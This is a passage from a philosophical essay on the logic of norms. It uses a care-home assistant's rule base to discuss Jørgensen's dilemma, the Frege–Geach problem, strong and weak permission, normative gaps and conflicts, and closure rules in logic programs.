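Jørgensen suggested two solutions. One is to define valid inference by a property that orders have, instead of by truth. Albert Hofstadter and J. C. C. McKinsey proposed satisfaction in 1939, where an order is satisfied if what it commands is the case. Ross discussed using whether a norm is in force instead. The other solution is to pair each order with a statement and use the logic of the statements to determine which orders follow from others. "Risto, close the door!" could be paired with "Risto closes the door", which describes what the order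 demands. It could also be paired with a statement that someone is commanding that the door be closed. Jørgensen pointed out that such a statement commands nothing and that people can check whether it is true.

The descriptive reading takes the last of these options. The stored rule becomes the general statement "for every visitor, the manager's code forbids telling that visitor a diagnosis". The conclusion follows from this statement and the particular fact that the woman is a visitor, just as "Socrates is mortal" follows from "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man".

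### Verdicts after an "if"

Verdicts also appear in the conditions of other rules. In the earlier rule for recording violations, `breach(X, A) :- imp(X, A), done(A)`, the verdict "impermissible" comes after the "if" (`:-`) and does not forbid anything there.

Geach turned this feature of language into an argument in *Assertion* (1965). His target was the theory that to call an act bad is to condemn it and not to describe it. A father reasons as follows:

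- If it is bad to do something, it is bad to get your little brother to do it.
- Tormenting the cat is bad.
- So getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad.

Other philosophers often use lying instead of the cat in this example. In the first line, the father isn't condemning anything, since he hasn't yet mentioned any particular act. But the argument works only if "bad" means the same thing all four times, so its meaning can't be the act of condemning. Geach credited the underlying point to the logician Gottlob Frege, who distinguished a sentence's content from the act of asserting it. Philosophers now call this the Frege–Geach problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Cognitivism in Ethics* treats it and Jørgensen's dilemma as two aspects of the logic of norms.

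An order does not fit well as the condition of a rule. Woods, in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, points out that an imperative can follow "then", as in "If there's beer in the fridge, get me one", but that putting "get me one" after "if" produces nonsense. `imp(manager, read_chart_aloud)` can be a condition of the rule for breaches if it states that the manager's code makes reading the chart aloud impermissible, but not if it is simply an order not to read the chart aloud.

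Philosophers have tried to meet Geach's challenge without turning moral sentences into descriptions. Schroeder (2008), in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?*, explains R. M. Hare's 1970 reply. "This is green" and "this is not green" are true in different circumstances, but "green" means the same in both, because "not" operates on the meaning of the simpler sentence. Hare thought that "not" could likewise operate on the speech act that "this is good" is suited to perform. Schroeder objects that this only promises a theory. For instance, a rule that turned every speech act into a promise to get married before July would not explain why "this is not good" contradicts "this is good".

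Explaining what moral conditionals express has proved difficult. Simon Blackburn suggested that "if stealing is wrong, then murder is wrong" expresses disapproval of a state of mind, namely disapproving of stealing without disapproving of murder. Anyone who accepts the conditional and disapproves of stealing must also disapprove of murder or else disapprove of their own attitudes. Mark van Roojen objected in 1996 that on this account the conditional expresses the same attitude as "it is wrong to disapprove of stealing without disapproving of murder". But that sentence and "stealing is wrong" do not entail that murder is wrong. The sentence is about a combination of attitudes, and it could be true even if murder were fine.

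A programmer who reads the entries as reports can ignore all this. The statement that a code makes an act impermissible means the same thing whether it comes before or after an "if", and ordinary logic already covers it.

### One more fact about the code

The price of this convenience shows up once the program reaches a conclusion. Suppose the manager also decides that volunteers count as visitors. Ben is a volunteer who reads to the residents, and the programmer writes:

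```
forbids(manager, tell_diagnosis(P)) :- counts_as(manager, P, visitor).
counts_as(manager, P, visitor) :- volunteer(P).
volunteer(ben).

?- forbids(manager, tell_diagnosis(ben)).
```

The query succeeds. The first two lines report what the manager's code contains, and the conclusion reports that her code forbids telling Ben a diagnosis. A nurse who thinks the policy on volunteers is silly can accept every line and still tell Ben without contradicting herself, although she would be breaking a rule.

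To get from the conclusion to "don't tell Ben", the program needs something like "Do what the manager's code requires". That is an order, so it has no truth value, and an inference that uses it is the kind Jørgensen found puzzling. Replacing the order with a report that the manager's code requires everyone to follow it doesn't help. The report may well be true, but it is another fact about the code, and the nurse can accept it too. The descriptive reading thus removes Jørgensen's dilemma from the rule base, but the dilemma remains when the program has to act.

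The same loss occurs for the father in Geach's example. If "bad" means "bad by our family's rules" each time, his argument is valid and meets Geach's demand for a constant meaning. But the father wanted to condemn getting a little brother to torment the cat, and his conclusion now describes the family's rules instead. A child could agree with that description and still set out to torment the cat.

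### Repeating a rule and applying it

Premise 1 ties the answer to the contents of the rule base, but it does not follow that the answer describes them. Guastini (2018), in *Normative Propositions Reconsidered*, accepts that some statements about norms are true or false, such as that a given authority issued a norm, that the norm belongs to a certain system, or that a court applied it in a certain case. He denies that a sentence that merely restates a norm is such a statement.

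Guastini gives the example of a statute that punishes murder with imprisonment. A lawyer writes, "Murder ought to be punished with imprisonment." Guastini argues that this sentence is about the punishment of murderers and not about any norm. It also adds no information about the legal system, since it only repeats the legislator's command, which is already in the statute. If the lawyer writes instead that Mr. Smith, the murderer, ought to be punished with imprisonment, he is applying the norm to a case, and Guastini counts that as a disguised prescription with no truth value.

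Both kinds of sentence have counterparts in the care home. A stored line `forbidden(tells_diagnosis)` seems to repeat the manager's rule, while the answer about Omar's visitor resembles the sentence about Mr. Smith.

The weaker part of the objection is that an answer that repeats a stored rule tells us nothing new, because that depends on who is listening. Reading a railway timetable aloud adds nothing to the timetable, but a passenger who hasn't seen it learns when the train leaves, and a careless reader can misinform him. In the same way, a family on its first visit to the care home can learn a rule from the answer or be misinformed by it.

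The complaint that an echo isn't about a norm is stronger, but its force depends on how the programmer writes the entry. Guastini presents the view he is attacking in sentences of the form "According to the normative system S, p is forbidden". The lawyer's sentences leave out the opening phrase. A line such as `imp(manager, A)` keeps the reference to a source, and the programmer can expand it into "this norm belongs to the manager's code", which is the kind of statement Guastini accepts. An entry with no source is more exposed to his objection, because it could be about a code or just about the assistant's conduct.

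An engine can także misapply a norm to a case. Suppose the woman asking about Omar is his doctor, but the camera misreads her badge and the engine answers that telling her is forbidden. The answer is false, because none of the manager's three rules forbids telling her and the engine's answer doesn't change that. In contrast, a judge's decision about Mr. Smith can bind him until a higher court overturns it, even if the judge got the facts wrong.

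Guastini also argues that issuing one norm never entails issuing another, because issuing a norm is an event and events have no logical relations to one another. The manager banned telling visitors a diagnosis, and the program derives from this that reading a chart aloud near a visitor is impermissible. But she never issued a norm about charts, so the program's "yes" is false if it means that her code contains one.

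Some formal work on norms makes a similar distinction. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) discusses input/output logic, where a set of conditional norms takes facts as input and gives obligations as output. A normative system in this framework does not imply further norms, and one can say at most that it "accepts" a norm or that the norm would be redundant in it. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) also separates norms from the obligations they generate when they apply. On this distinction, the yes about the chart should mean "given who is in the room, the manager's norms generate a prohibition on reading this chart aloud". That statement is true or false, and it can be true even if she has never thought about charts.

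However, the answer also depends on how the engine derives obligations from norms, which the manager didn't choose. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* allows a code to contain two conflicting norms, but does not allow the same act to be both forbidden and permitted. An engine that follows this approach has to resolve the conflict, or withhold a verdict, before it answers. If the programmer decided how, the answer partly reports the programmer's decision, even though it is attributed to the manager. Premise 1 therefore needs to mention the engine's rules of derivation as well as the rule base.

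### The same sentence with and without authority

A programmer who sees a query return `true` can misread the word "true" in premise 2. In formal semantics, a formula is true in a model, a mathematical structure that assigns values to formulas. A logician can define these assignments whatever people use the formulas for. Woods describes philosophers who hold that moral sentences express attitudes and not beliefs, yet adopt a more or less standard semantics for them, sometimes one based on truth conditions. He warns that this may just move the difficulty elsewhere, because somebody still has to interpret the formal semantics. The `true` that a query returns also needs interpreting. It shows that a proof succeeded, which can happen whether the formula is a report, an order or a move in a game.

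Hilpinen thinks the manager's announcement "Visitors may not see medical records" and the guide's repetition of it have the same content, a normative proposition that can be true or false. The utterances differ because the manager has the authority to make the proposition true by announcing it, whereas the guide's statement is true only if it fits existing rules. Hilpinen argues that the content must be the same because otherwise the guide would not be correctly reporting what the manager laid down. He concludes that one logic serves for both norms and reports of them. Alchourrón and Bulygin deny this, for reasons that belong to the formal logic of norm-propositions.

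If he is right, premise 2 doesn't apply only to reports. The manager's own announcement is also true because of what her code contains, from the moment she makes it.

The premise can be repaired by asking whether making the statement changes the code. The manager's announcement adds a rule, but the guide's remark leaves the rules as they were, however often the guide repeats it. Running a query also leaves the manager's code unchanged. So on Hilpinen's account too, the answer to a query counts as a report, even though he rejects the idea that reports have a special kind of content.

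A stored line, unlike the answer to a query, can create a rule. Suppose the care home's manager makes a rule by typing it into a settings screen. Hilpinen counts the written sentences of authoritative legal texts as normative utterances, and the line she types would be one. It creates the rule that the answer to a later query reports. He traces this distinction back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who called a book of law authoritative if the legislator composed it and unauthoritative if anybody else did. A rule base can be either kind of book, and the notation will look the same. The three-premise argument therefore supports a conclusion about answers to queries, but it does not automatically extend to every stored line.

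Hilpinen also thinks that the reference to a particular code comes from the context and is not part of what the sentence means. A guide in the lobby, for example, doesn't need to add "in this care home". A program has no such setting, so the programmer has to supply the context. The label `manager` is one way to do this, and the separate partition in which SocialBot keeps Karli's rules is another.

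### An answer that stops an action

Premise 3 is the easiest to doubt if you look at how the assistant behaves. Its program contains an instruction to decline whenever the query about a disclosure returns yes. If an engineer stored the rule in Bulygin's longer form, "there is a norm forbidding this", the entry would still stop the assistant from speaking, just as an order would. Without the entry, the assistant might tell visitors what is wrong with Omar. The kind of constraint that Gupta and colleagues use can also block an action. So an entry that controls what the program does seems to be a command, whatever its format.

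One reply is that reports often guide action too. A driver who reads in a guidebook that parking is forbidden on a certain street drives on, although the guidebook's author has no power to forbid parking. Hilpinen cites the philosopher Hans Kamp's point that telling people they may do something either gives them a new option or asserts that they already have it. If the assertion is true, they have the option either way. Hilpinen concludes that the two kinds of utterance carry the same information and can guide action in the same way. An effect on action is therefore not enough to show that the answer "yes" is an order.

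The same entry can also have different effects in different agents. Broersen and colleagues describe an architecture called BOID, in which beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires interact to produce an agent's goals. A "benevolent" agent gives priority to norms, and an "egocentric" one does not. If both stored the manager's rule in identical words, only the benevolent agent would let it override its other aims, because each agent's ranking of its motives is separate from the stored rule.

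These replies work for the engine but are less convincing for the assistant as a whole. The driver can read the guidebook and park anyway, and an egocentric agent can put its own desires first. But the care-home assistant has a fixed connection from "forbidden" to silence, with no step at which it could do otherwise, so the entry and the connection together function as an order. Premise 3 is true because it concerns only the engine, and the conclusion has the same limit. The engine can produce only reports even if the machine containing it treats every one as binding.

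Premise 3 also fails for the engine if the manager announces that whatever the assistant declares forbidden is forbidden. Visitors to the storeroom would then have to ask the assistant, and a "no" would be binding even if no earlier rule covered them. The manager would have delegated some of her authority to the program, so running a query could change what a visitor may do. But the delegation comes from her announcement, so an engineer will not find it by inspecting the code that runs the query.

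### Correcting the list or the basket

A report and an order can have the same wording and the same effect, but one way to tell them apart is by how people correct mistakes. Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard example in *Intention* (1957), which Michael Thompson summarises in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998). A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. The two lists may match word for word. But if the shopper's list doesn't match the basket, he changes what is in the basket, whereas the detective would change his list. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Anscombe described it as a difference between mistakes in performance and mistakes in judgment, a distinction that Frost (2012) develops into a theory of intentional action.

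We can test a line in a rule base the same way, by asking what would make it wrong. If it would be wrong because it doesn't match what somebody's code contains, people are using it as a report. If it could be wrong only by making the program act badly, they are using it as a prescription.

The two faults often occur together, so the useful cases are those with only one. Suppose the manager decides that the assistant may tell close relatives a diagnosis, and the programmer records this correctly. A resident's estranged son then learns something that his father wanted to keep from him. One maintainer says that the entry is fine because it records what the manager decided, and that anyone who dislikes the result should talk to the manager. This maintainer treats the entry as a report. Another maintainer changes the entry to "forbidden" without asking anybody, because he thinks the assistant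 shouldn't disclose such things. He treats the entry as an instruction to the assistant. If it was a report, his change made it false, since the manager's decision still stands.

SocialBot's entries about Karli report norms. If she doesn't mind her mother knowing about her prescriptions, an entry saying she does is wrong, even if keeping quiet turns out to be good for her. The rules in Dargasz's bridge robot state norms, because the moral judge adds one when the robot has overlooked something it should have taken into account. Somebody who believes in moral truths could give a third answer, that an entry like "killing is wrong" describes morality itself rather than anybody's code, and would be mistaken if killing were in fact all right.

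Some entries both state a norm and report one. The care-home assistant may use the same line to tell families what the rules are and to decide when to stay silent. If that line is accurate but harmful, the programmer misinforms the families by changing it and lets the harm continue by leaving it alone. Storing the record and the constraint on separate lines, as with the rule about falls, avoids this problem. If the manager's rule is harmful, the programmer can suspend the constraint while the manager reconsiders, and the assistant can still tell an inspector accurately what the rule is.

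## The logic of what a code says

An inspector asks the care-home assistant whether the home forbids telling visitors what medication a resident takes. The manager has no rule about this, so the query for a prohibition fails and the assistant answers, "No, that isn't forbidden." The inspector writes down that the home permits it, which is a mistake because the manager never gave permission. But if the manager had said "that isn't forbidden" while laying down rules at a staff meeting, the staff could have taken it as permission.

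Differences of this kind led Alchourrón and Bulygin to conclude that reports about norms need a different logic from the norms themselves. Hilpinen thinks one logic is enough for both. In *Verdad, enunciados jurídicos y lógica deóntica* (2025), Navarro credits Alchourrón with proving in 1969 that the two logics match only for codes that are complete and consistent. A complete code has no gaps, meaning acts that it neither permits nor forbids, and a consistent code has no conflicts, such as an act that it both permits and forbids.

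This result also affects a proposed solution to Jørgensen's dilemma. In the early 1960s von Wright and the legal theorist Hans Kelsen held that logic applies to norms indirectly, through the statements that describe them. If the two logics differ, an inference that is valid for the statements may not hold for the norms.

### Obligatory and permitted according to someone

Åqvist starts with a logic of norms and then adds a way to attribute norms to somebody. In the formulas below, `¬` means "not".

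```
O A      it ought to be that A
P A      it may be that A; equivalent to ¬O¬A
N_x B    B follows from what x has laid down
M_x B    B is compatible with what x has laid down; equivalent to ¬N_x ¬B
```

Alchourrón and Bulygin introduced the operator N, and Åqvist added M as its counterpart. Here x is the care-home manager. Combining the operators gives the four reports that matter for a rule base:

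```
N_x O A     A is obligatory according to x
N_x O¬A     A is forbidden according to x
N_x P A     A is strongly permitted by x
M_x P A     A is weakly permitted by x
```

Strong permission means that the manager's code contains or implies a norm permitting the act. Weak permission means only that permitting it would be compatible with everything she has laid down.

Åqvist likes these definitions because O and P each keep one meaning throughout. The manager uses `O¬A` to lay down a prohibition, and the guide reports it by putting `N_x` in front of the same formula. This fits Hilpinen's point that the guide's report must have the manager's norm as its content, while still allowing reports to follow their own logic.

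The letter matters most when one code contains norms about another. Suppose a health regulator obliges the manager to issue a rule that staff must report falls. With r for the regulator and m for the manager, we write this as `N_r O N_m O A`. It doesn't follow that the manager has issued the rule, which would be `N_m O A`. Alchourrón and Bulygin read some criminal law this way. On their reading, a penal code that sets eight to 25 years in prison for homicide requires judges to issue further norms, namely sentences.

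The manager's rules are conditional, which causes a small difficulty. From "if she is a visitor, telling her is forbidden" and "she is a visitor", it follows that telling her is forbidden. But as Navarro points out, a report that the manager's code contains the conditional norm isn't a conditional, so we can't draw the same inference from it. In Åqvist's logic, the fact has to be inside the operator too, and the manager never laid down that this woman is a visitor. The simplest repair is to let `N_x` cover both the manager's rules and the facts in the assistant's files. The examples below do this, though it has a drawback that will become clear later.

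### Two ways to deny a prohibition

The inspector's mistake came from the word "not". Someone who says that the home does not forbid an act could mean either of two things:

```
¬N_x O¬A    no prohibition of A follows from x's code
N_x ¬O¬A    it follows from x's code that A is not forbidden
```

A report that a code prohibits something can be negated in two ways, which Rodríguez, in *Naturaleza y lógica de las proposiciones normativas*, calls external and internal negation and explains in terms of membership. The external negation denies the report and is true when the prohibition is not in the code. The internal negation is another report, about a norm that cancels or rules out the prohibition, and is true when the prohibition's own negation is in the code. Exactly one of a report and its external negation is true. A report and its internal negation can both be true if the code contains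 a conflict, or both be false if it contains a gap.

In the logic of norms, `¬O¬A` is the same as `P A`, so the internal negation of a prohibition is a strong permission. Its external negation is a weak permission, which takes two steps to show:

```
M_x P A
¬N_x ¬P A     by the definition of M_x
¬N_x O¬A      because "A may not be" is the same norm as "it ought to be that not A"
```

A weak permission is therefore just the absence of a prohibition, and nobody needs to have granted it. In an example from *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020), which represents norms as preferences, a code includes a norm permitting people to have cats or not, as they like, but no norm about bobcats. Having a cat is strongly permitted, and having a bobcat only weakly. The paper represents the strong permission as an equal preference for having and not having a cat, and the weak permission as no preference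 either way.

To tell whether a code expressly permits an act or just doesn't mention it, Rodríguez imagines that the authority later forbids the act. If a manager bans something she has never mentioned, she only adds a rule to her code, but if she had expressly permitted it, the ban conflicts with that permission.

Programmers need to be careful here because neither negation in an answer set program is the internal one. The three relevant expressions are:

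```
not forbids(manager, A)     the program cannot prove that her code forbids A
-forbids(manager, A)        the program can prove that her code does not forbid A
permits(manager, A)         her code contains or implies a permission of A
```

The first two deny that there is a prohibition, the second on stronger evidence. Someone who has read the manager's whole rule book and found nothing about bobcats could enter the second, even though the book grants no permission. The third states a permission, so it needs its own predicate. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) makes the same point about rule-based systems, where a strong permission must come from an explicit permissive norm.

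### When the two permissions coincide

"Strong" and "weak" suggest that anything strongly permitted is also weakly permitted. According to Rodríguez, von Wright chose the words because he assumed exactly that, and Rodríguez prefers "positive" and "negative". Whether the assumption holds depends on the code. Writing out both implications makes the condition visible (`∧` is "and", `∨` is "or", `→` is "if … then"):

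```
strong implies weak     N_x P A → ¬N_x O¬A
which is the same as    ¬(N_x P A ∧ N_x O¬A)

weak implies strong     ¬N_x O¬A → N_x P A
which is the same as    N_x O¬A ∨ N_x P A
```

The second line is the condition that the code does not both permit and forbid A, so a strong permission guarantees a weak one only where there is no conflict. The last line is the condition that the code either forbids A or permits it, so a weak permission guarantees a strong one only where there is no gap. If both conditions hold for every act, the two permissions coincide, there is only one way to deny a prohibition, and reports of norms follow the same logic as the norms themselves. This result is Alchourrón's, and it means that Hilpinen's single logic works for codes without gaps or conflicts. For other codes, a defender of Hilpinen's view would have to explain why "it isn't forbidden" works differently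 in a report.

Real codes do not always meet the two conditions. In *Two Adaptive Logics of Norm-Propositions*, Beirlaen and Straßer (2012) quote Alchourrón and Bulygin, who say that civil codes usually have four to six thousand provisions, all enacted on the same day, so it is not surprising that some contradict each other. Some critics doubted that "obligatory" logically implies "permitted", because lawyers often find the same act both obligatory and prohibited. According to Åqvist, Alchourrón had earlier replied that these critics were really talking about reports of what a code says. It can be true both that a code makes an act obligatory and that it prohibits the act, but in the logic of norms, obligation and prohibition of the same act remain incompatible.

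Rodríguez suggests that the logic of norms describes how a rational legislator would make rules, and that such a legislator would neither contradict herself nor leave acts unsettled. The requirement to avoid contradiction is convincing, but the requirement to settle every act is demanding. The care-home manager, for example, has sensibly issued no norm about watering the plants.

### Four results from two questions

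The three rules for the assistant already produce three of the four possible results. A conflict needs one more rule. During an outbreak of flu, the manager wants families to know what is going on, and she announces a temporary rule:

4. Until Sunday, telling a visiting relative a resident's diagnosis is permitted.

She doesn't say whether this is an exception to the first rule, which forbids telling visitors a diagnosis. Omar's sister now visits him. The first three rows of the table use the original three rules, and the last row adds the temporary one.

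| Act | Forbidden? | Strongly permitted? | Weakly permitted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling Omar's doctor his medication | No | Yes | Yes | Only permitted |
| Telling a visitor Omar's diagnosis | Yes | No | No | Only forbidden |
| Telling a visitor Omar's medication | No | No | Yes | Gap |
| Telling Omar's visiting sister his diagnosis, under the temporary rule | Yes | Yes | No | Conflict |

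A program that checks only whether an answer is forbidden gets the same result for the doctor as for the gap, and the same result for the ordinary visitor as for the sister. So the assistant turns the sister away without any sign that the manager permitted an answer yesterday. If the program checked only whether an answer is permitted, the assistant would tell her, again without any sign of a conflict. Either way, the programmer has settled the conflict by accident in choosing what the program checks.

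Asking both questions separates all four results. But the second question has to be about strong permission, because the weak-permission column is always the reverse of the first and adds no information. Berreby and colleagues' rules and the norm records of Criado and colleagues offer just this uninformative pair, so neither can report a gap or show the sister's case as a conflict. With separate predicates, the queries for her are:

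```
?- forbids(manager, tell(sister, diagnosis(omar))).     yes
?- permits(manager, tell(sister, diagnosis(omar))).     yes
```

If both answers are yes, the programmer should ask the manager what she meant. She may reply that the temporary rule was an exception, which is how lawyers often treat a permission that comes after a general ban. The program can then rank the permission above the ban, and the case moves to the first row. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* allows several such exceptions to one prohibition, ranked in order of preference.

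Some engines rank conflicting rules before they return an answer. In *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, strong permission always implies weak permission, because the engine derives a permission only if no prohibition applies successfully or prevails over it. This suits a program that has to act, but it removes the evidence of conflict that an inspector needs to judge whether the rule book needs repair.

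In a gap, both queries fail. The logic describes that situation accurately but leaves the gap open, because it has no closure rule, a default that would settle every gap by permitting or by forbidding.

### A conflict that spreads

The fourth row of the table used a different set of rules from the first three because Åqvist's logic requires it. `N_x` covers everything that follows from the manager's code, and a contradiction implies every statement. Once the code contains a conflict about Omar's sister, it also implies that telling the doctor is forbidden and that selling the piano is obligatory.

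Åqvist's truth conditions show how this happens. `N_x B` is true if B holds in every situation compatible with what x has laid down. If the manager has laid down a contradiction, no situation is compatible with it, so B holds vacuously because there is no compatible situation in which it fails. Åqvist requires at least one ideal situation for O, but he doesn't require at least one compatible situation for `N_x`, so that conflicts can be reported.

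Before the sister arrives, the manager's rules are consistent, but they imply that no resident has a visiting relative. Telling such a relative would be both forbidden and permitted, which the logic of norms rules out. When the assistant records that the sister is a visiting relative, that fact contradicts what the rules imply.

Rodríguez concludes that a closed code (one that includes everything it implies) can't have both gaps and conflicts, even about different acts. If it has a conflict about one act, it both permits and forbids every act, which leaves no gaps. However, people who have worked from a large rule book have probably found both.

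The damage is limited to the program's reports of what the code says. The program would conclude that the manager's code requires selling the piano, but not that anybody has sold it or that Maria has fallen. Beirlaen and Straßer still consider this a serious fault. As they say, no judge would accept that one conflict in a legal order makes everything obligatory. The fault comes from combining `N_x` with a logic of norms that rules out conflicts, and they note that von Wright came to question that logic.

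### Looking up only what somebody issued

One way to stop a conflict from spreading to other norms is to drop the requirement that a code includes its consequences. Rodríguez describes a late sketch by von Wright, published in 2000, that does this. In that sketch, a report is true if the authority issued the norm, and nothing follows about other norms, except that one wording may replace another that is logically equivalent. A conflict about Omar's sister is then two entries on a list, and it implies nothing about the piano.

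Von Wright's sketch also blocks some very ordinary inferences. Suppose the manager orders the assistant to alert a nurse and log the fall. In Åqvist's logic, her code obliges it to alert a nurse, because an obligation to do both implies an obligation to do each. In von Wright's sketch, it would be a further question whether she had issued a norm about alerting alone. Alchourrón and Bulygin considered a similar case, in which a ruler called Rex commands two things together and never mentions either separately. They thought each was obligatory in his system, because they defined a system as what he commanded plus everything that follows from it.

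The step from "obligatory" to "permitted" goes as well, and a program could fail badly without it. Imagine that the programmer, being cautious, lets the assistant do only what the manager's code strongly permits. Maria falls. The third rule makes it obligatory to alert a nurse, but no entry on the list permits it:

```
?- obligatory(manager, alert(maria)).    yes
?- permits(manager, alert(maria)).       no
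```

The assistant stays silent while Maria lies on the floor. The programmer can fix this by adding the missing inference as a rule, `permits(X, A) :- obligatory(X, A).` The rule makes obligatory acts permitted without adding the principle that a contradiction implies everything. Most logic programs work this way, somewhere between a bare list and a closed code. The program derives whatever its rules allow, and `forbids(manager, a)` and `permits(manager, a)` can both be true because the program treats them as unrelated statements. If the programmer had written the permission as `-forbids(manager, a)`, the two would contradict and the answer set program would have no answer set.

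Choosing between the list and the closed code partly means deciding what counts as the manager's code. Navarro observes that legal theorists disagree widely about whether the logical consequences of valid norms are themselves valid norms. Alchourrón and Bulygin assumed that they are. Guastini objects that issuing one norm never entails issuing another, which supports the list. Rodríguez compares the two approaches with theories of belief, where some researchers study only a person's basic beliefs and others include everything those beliefs imply. A basic set is finite, which suits a computer. A person's basic beliefs are often hard to identify, but legal systems have accepted criteria for telling enacted norms from derived ones. A rule base can keep this distinction too if the assistant tells the inspector whether the manager issued a rule or the program derived it.

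Beirlaen and Straßer try to keep more of the closed code while containing its conflicts. Their basic logic weakens the word "not" inside obligations and permissions, so that a conflict about one act implies nothing about unrelated acts. But this logic is too weak. Suppose the assistant must alert either the nurse or the doctor, and must not alert the doctor. It should follow that the assistant must alert the nurse, but the basic logic doesn't allow this inference, because the code might conflict with itself by also requiring the assistant to alert the doctor, and that requirement alone would satisfy the first rule.

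They therefore add a second layer, which assumes that there are no conflicts or gaps except where the stored norms show otherwise. With only the two rules about the nurse and the doctor, the program concludes that it must alert the nurse. If someone then adds a rule that it must alert the doctor, the program withdraws that conclusion. For a code with no conflicts or gaps, this layered logic gives the same results as standard deontic logic. It is an attractive description of how people read rule books, but its proofs are harder to follow because a later line can cancel an earlier one.

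### Obligations as atoms

Engesser and Ciabattoni contain conflicts between norms to similar effect by much simpler means, if one leaves aside the parts of their logic that deal with agents' beliefs. O and F, for "forbidden", can apply to a basic statement or to another norm, but not to a combination made with "and", "or" or "not". `O alert` and `F alert` are then different atoms, and neither is the negation of the other. An act can therefore be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction, and no unrelated conclusions follow. They took the restriction partly from the Mīmāṃsā school of Sanskrit philosophy, which understood each command as having a single goal.

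The restriction also blocks Ross's paradox. In standard deontic logic, an obligation to mail a letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it, since mailing it makes "mail it or burn it" true. By the same reasoning, the manager's code would oblige the assistant to alert a nurse or unplug the phone. Engesser and Ciabattoni's language has no formula for that obligation, so nobody can derive it. A programmer who wants to require two actions writes a separate obligation for each.

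Conditional norms are atoms too. Engesser and Ciabattoni explain why a plain "if" won't do. In classical logic, "if a resident falls, then selling the piano is obligatory" is true on any day when nobody falls, simply because its condition is false. Putting the facts inside `N_x`, as above, has the same effect, and this is the cost mentioned there. On a quiet day, the manager's code and the facts together imply every conditional norm about falls that anyone could think of. Engesser and Ciabattoni avoid this with a separate formula, `O(alert | fall)`, which is true only if the designer has put the norm there or it follows from other formulas. Two axioms connect such norms to the facts:

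```
O(r | p) ∧ p → O r
F(r | p) ∧ p → F r
```

When Maria falls, the program derives that alerting a nurse is obligatory. The condition p is an ordinary fact and doesn't have to be treated as part of the manager's code.

No axiom leads from one conditional norm to another. From `O(alert | fall)` the program can't derive `O(alert | fall ∧ night)`, the norm about falls at night. Åqvist's logic would derive it, because "if p, then r" always implies "if p and q, then r". In the care home, the difference doesn't change what the assistant must do, because if Maria falls at night she has fallen, and the original norm makes the alert obligatory. It does change what the assistant should tell the inspector, who may ask whether the manager has a rule specifically about falls at night. The manager has no such rule, so the narrower formula should stay underivable.

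This is close to what a programmer needs from a record of somebody's rules. The stored norms stay separate from the verdicts they produce, conflicts between obligations and prohibitions don't affect unrelated norms, and proofs are ordinary propositional proofs. Deciding whether a set of formulas is satisfiable is NP-complete, as in classical propositional logic, so existing solvers can do it.

Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic loses some useful consequences along with the absurd ones. If alerting a nurse always involves using the pager, Åqvist's logic makes using the pager obligatory whenever the alert is. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic, the two obligations are unconnected atoms, and the programmer has to add the link by hand. The formulas also don't show whose norms they are. The manager's rule about falls and the hospital's opposite rule would be written as `O alert` and `F alert`, which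 would look like contradictory rules from one person.

The lack of strong permission is a bigger loss for the care home. The logic that Engesser and Ciabattoni start from defines "permitted" as "not forbidden", and their restricted language has no separate operator for it. The doctor's and the visitor's medication queries therefore get the same result, since neither act is forbidden. The temporary rule about relatives causes a worse problem. It can only be written as "telling her is not forbidden", which contradicts the first rule, so the conflict again spreads to everything. A programmer could add a third kind of atom for explicit permissions and leave it logically independent of F. In the sister's case, the prohibition and the permission would then both be true, and the manager's code would supply neither for the visitor's question about medication.

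## Cases the rules do not mention

A gap in the manager's rules matters more when the person asking is a paramedic. Maria has fallen, and a nurse has called an ambulance. While the nurse stays with her, a paramedic stops at the screen in the corridor and asks the assistant what medication Maria takes. No rule mentions paramedics, and both queries fail:

```
?- forbids(manager, tell(paramedic, medication(maria))).    no
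?- permits(manager, tell(paramedic, medication(maria))).    no
```

One possible reason is that the manager's code has a gap because she never thought about paramedics. Both answers would then be correct, and only a new decision could settle the matter.

The programmer may instead have copied the manager's code incompletely. Suppose the manager told a staff meeting last spring that ambulance crews may see medication lists, and the programmer missed the meeting. The manager's code then permits the answer, and the second "no" is a false report of it. Somebody has to type in the missing rule, but this requires no new decision.

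The program may also have the right rule but fail to recognize that the case falls under it. Alchourrón and Bulygin distinguished two ways this happens to people applying the law, and *Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* (2006) examines the distinction. In a gap of knowledge, some fact about the case is missing. For example, the paramedic might be Maria's own doctor working a weekend ambulance shift, while the assistant registers only a uniform. In a gap of recognition, the facts are all available but a concept is vague. The manager's second rule permits telling "a resident's doctor", and it isn't clear whether that includes a paramedic treating the resident in an emergency. Lawyers fill gaps of knowledge with presumptions, whereas a vague concept needs a sharper definition. The article objects that Alchourrón and Bulygin had little reason to stress this difference, because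 they regarded vagueness as a kind of ignorance too. The difference is still useful to a programmer, because a better camera can supply a missing fact but can't determine what the manager meant by "doctor".

A program can even miss a connection that any member of staff would make. If the visitor log lists someone as a `physician` and the rule uses `doctor`, the query fails until the programmer adds a line linking the two words. Olson and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work on SocialBot, because their method assumes that the agent has the background knowledge to work out what a norm covers.

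The query returns "no" in all these cases. The rule base doesn't include the staff meeting, the doctor's weekend job or the manager's intentions, so the program can't determine which explanation is right.

### Two closure rules

A programmer can settle such cases in advance with a closure rule. The permissive version is that everything not forbidden is permitted, and the forbidding version is that everything not permitted is forbidden:

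```
permits(manager, A) :- act(A), not forbids(manager, A).    % permissive
forbids(manager, A) :- act(A), not permits(manager, A).    % forbidding
```

With only the first line, the assistant tells the paramedic what Maria takes, and with only the second, it refuses. Including both does not determine whether the assistant may tell the paramedic, because an answer set solver then returns one answer set in which telling is permitted and another in which it is forbidden.

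A program can also apply a closure rule that nobody wrote down. Here is a plan for answering questions about medication:

```
+asks(P, medication(R)) : not forbids(manager, tell(P, medication(R)))
   <- say(P, medication(R)).
```

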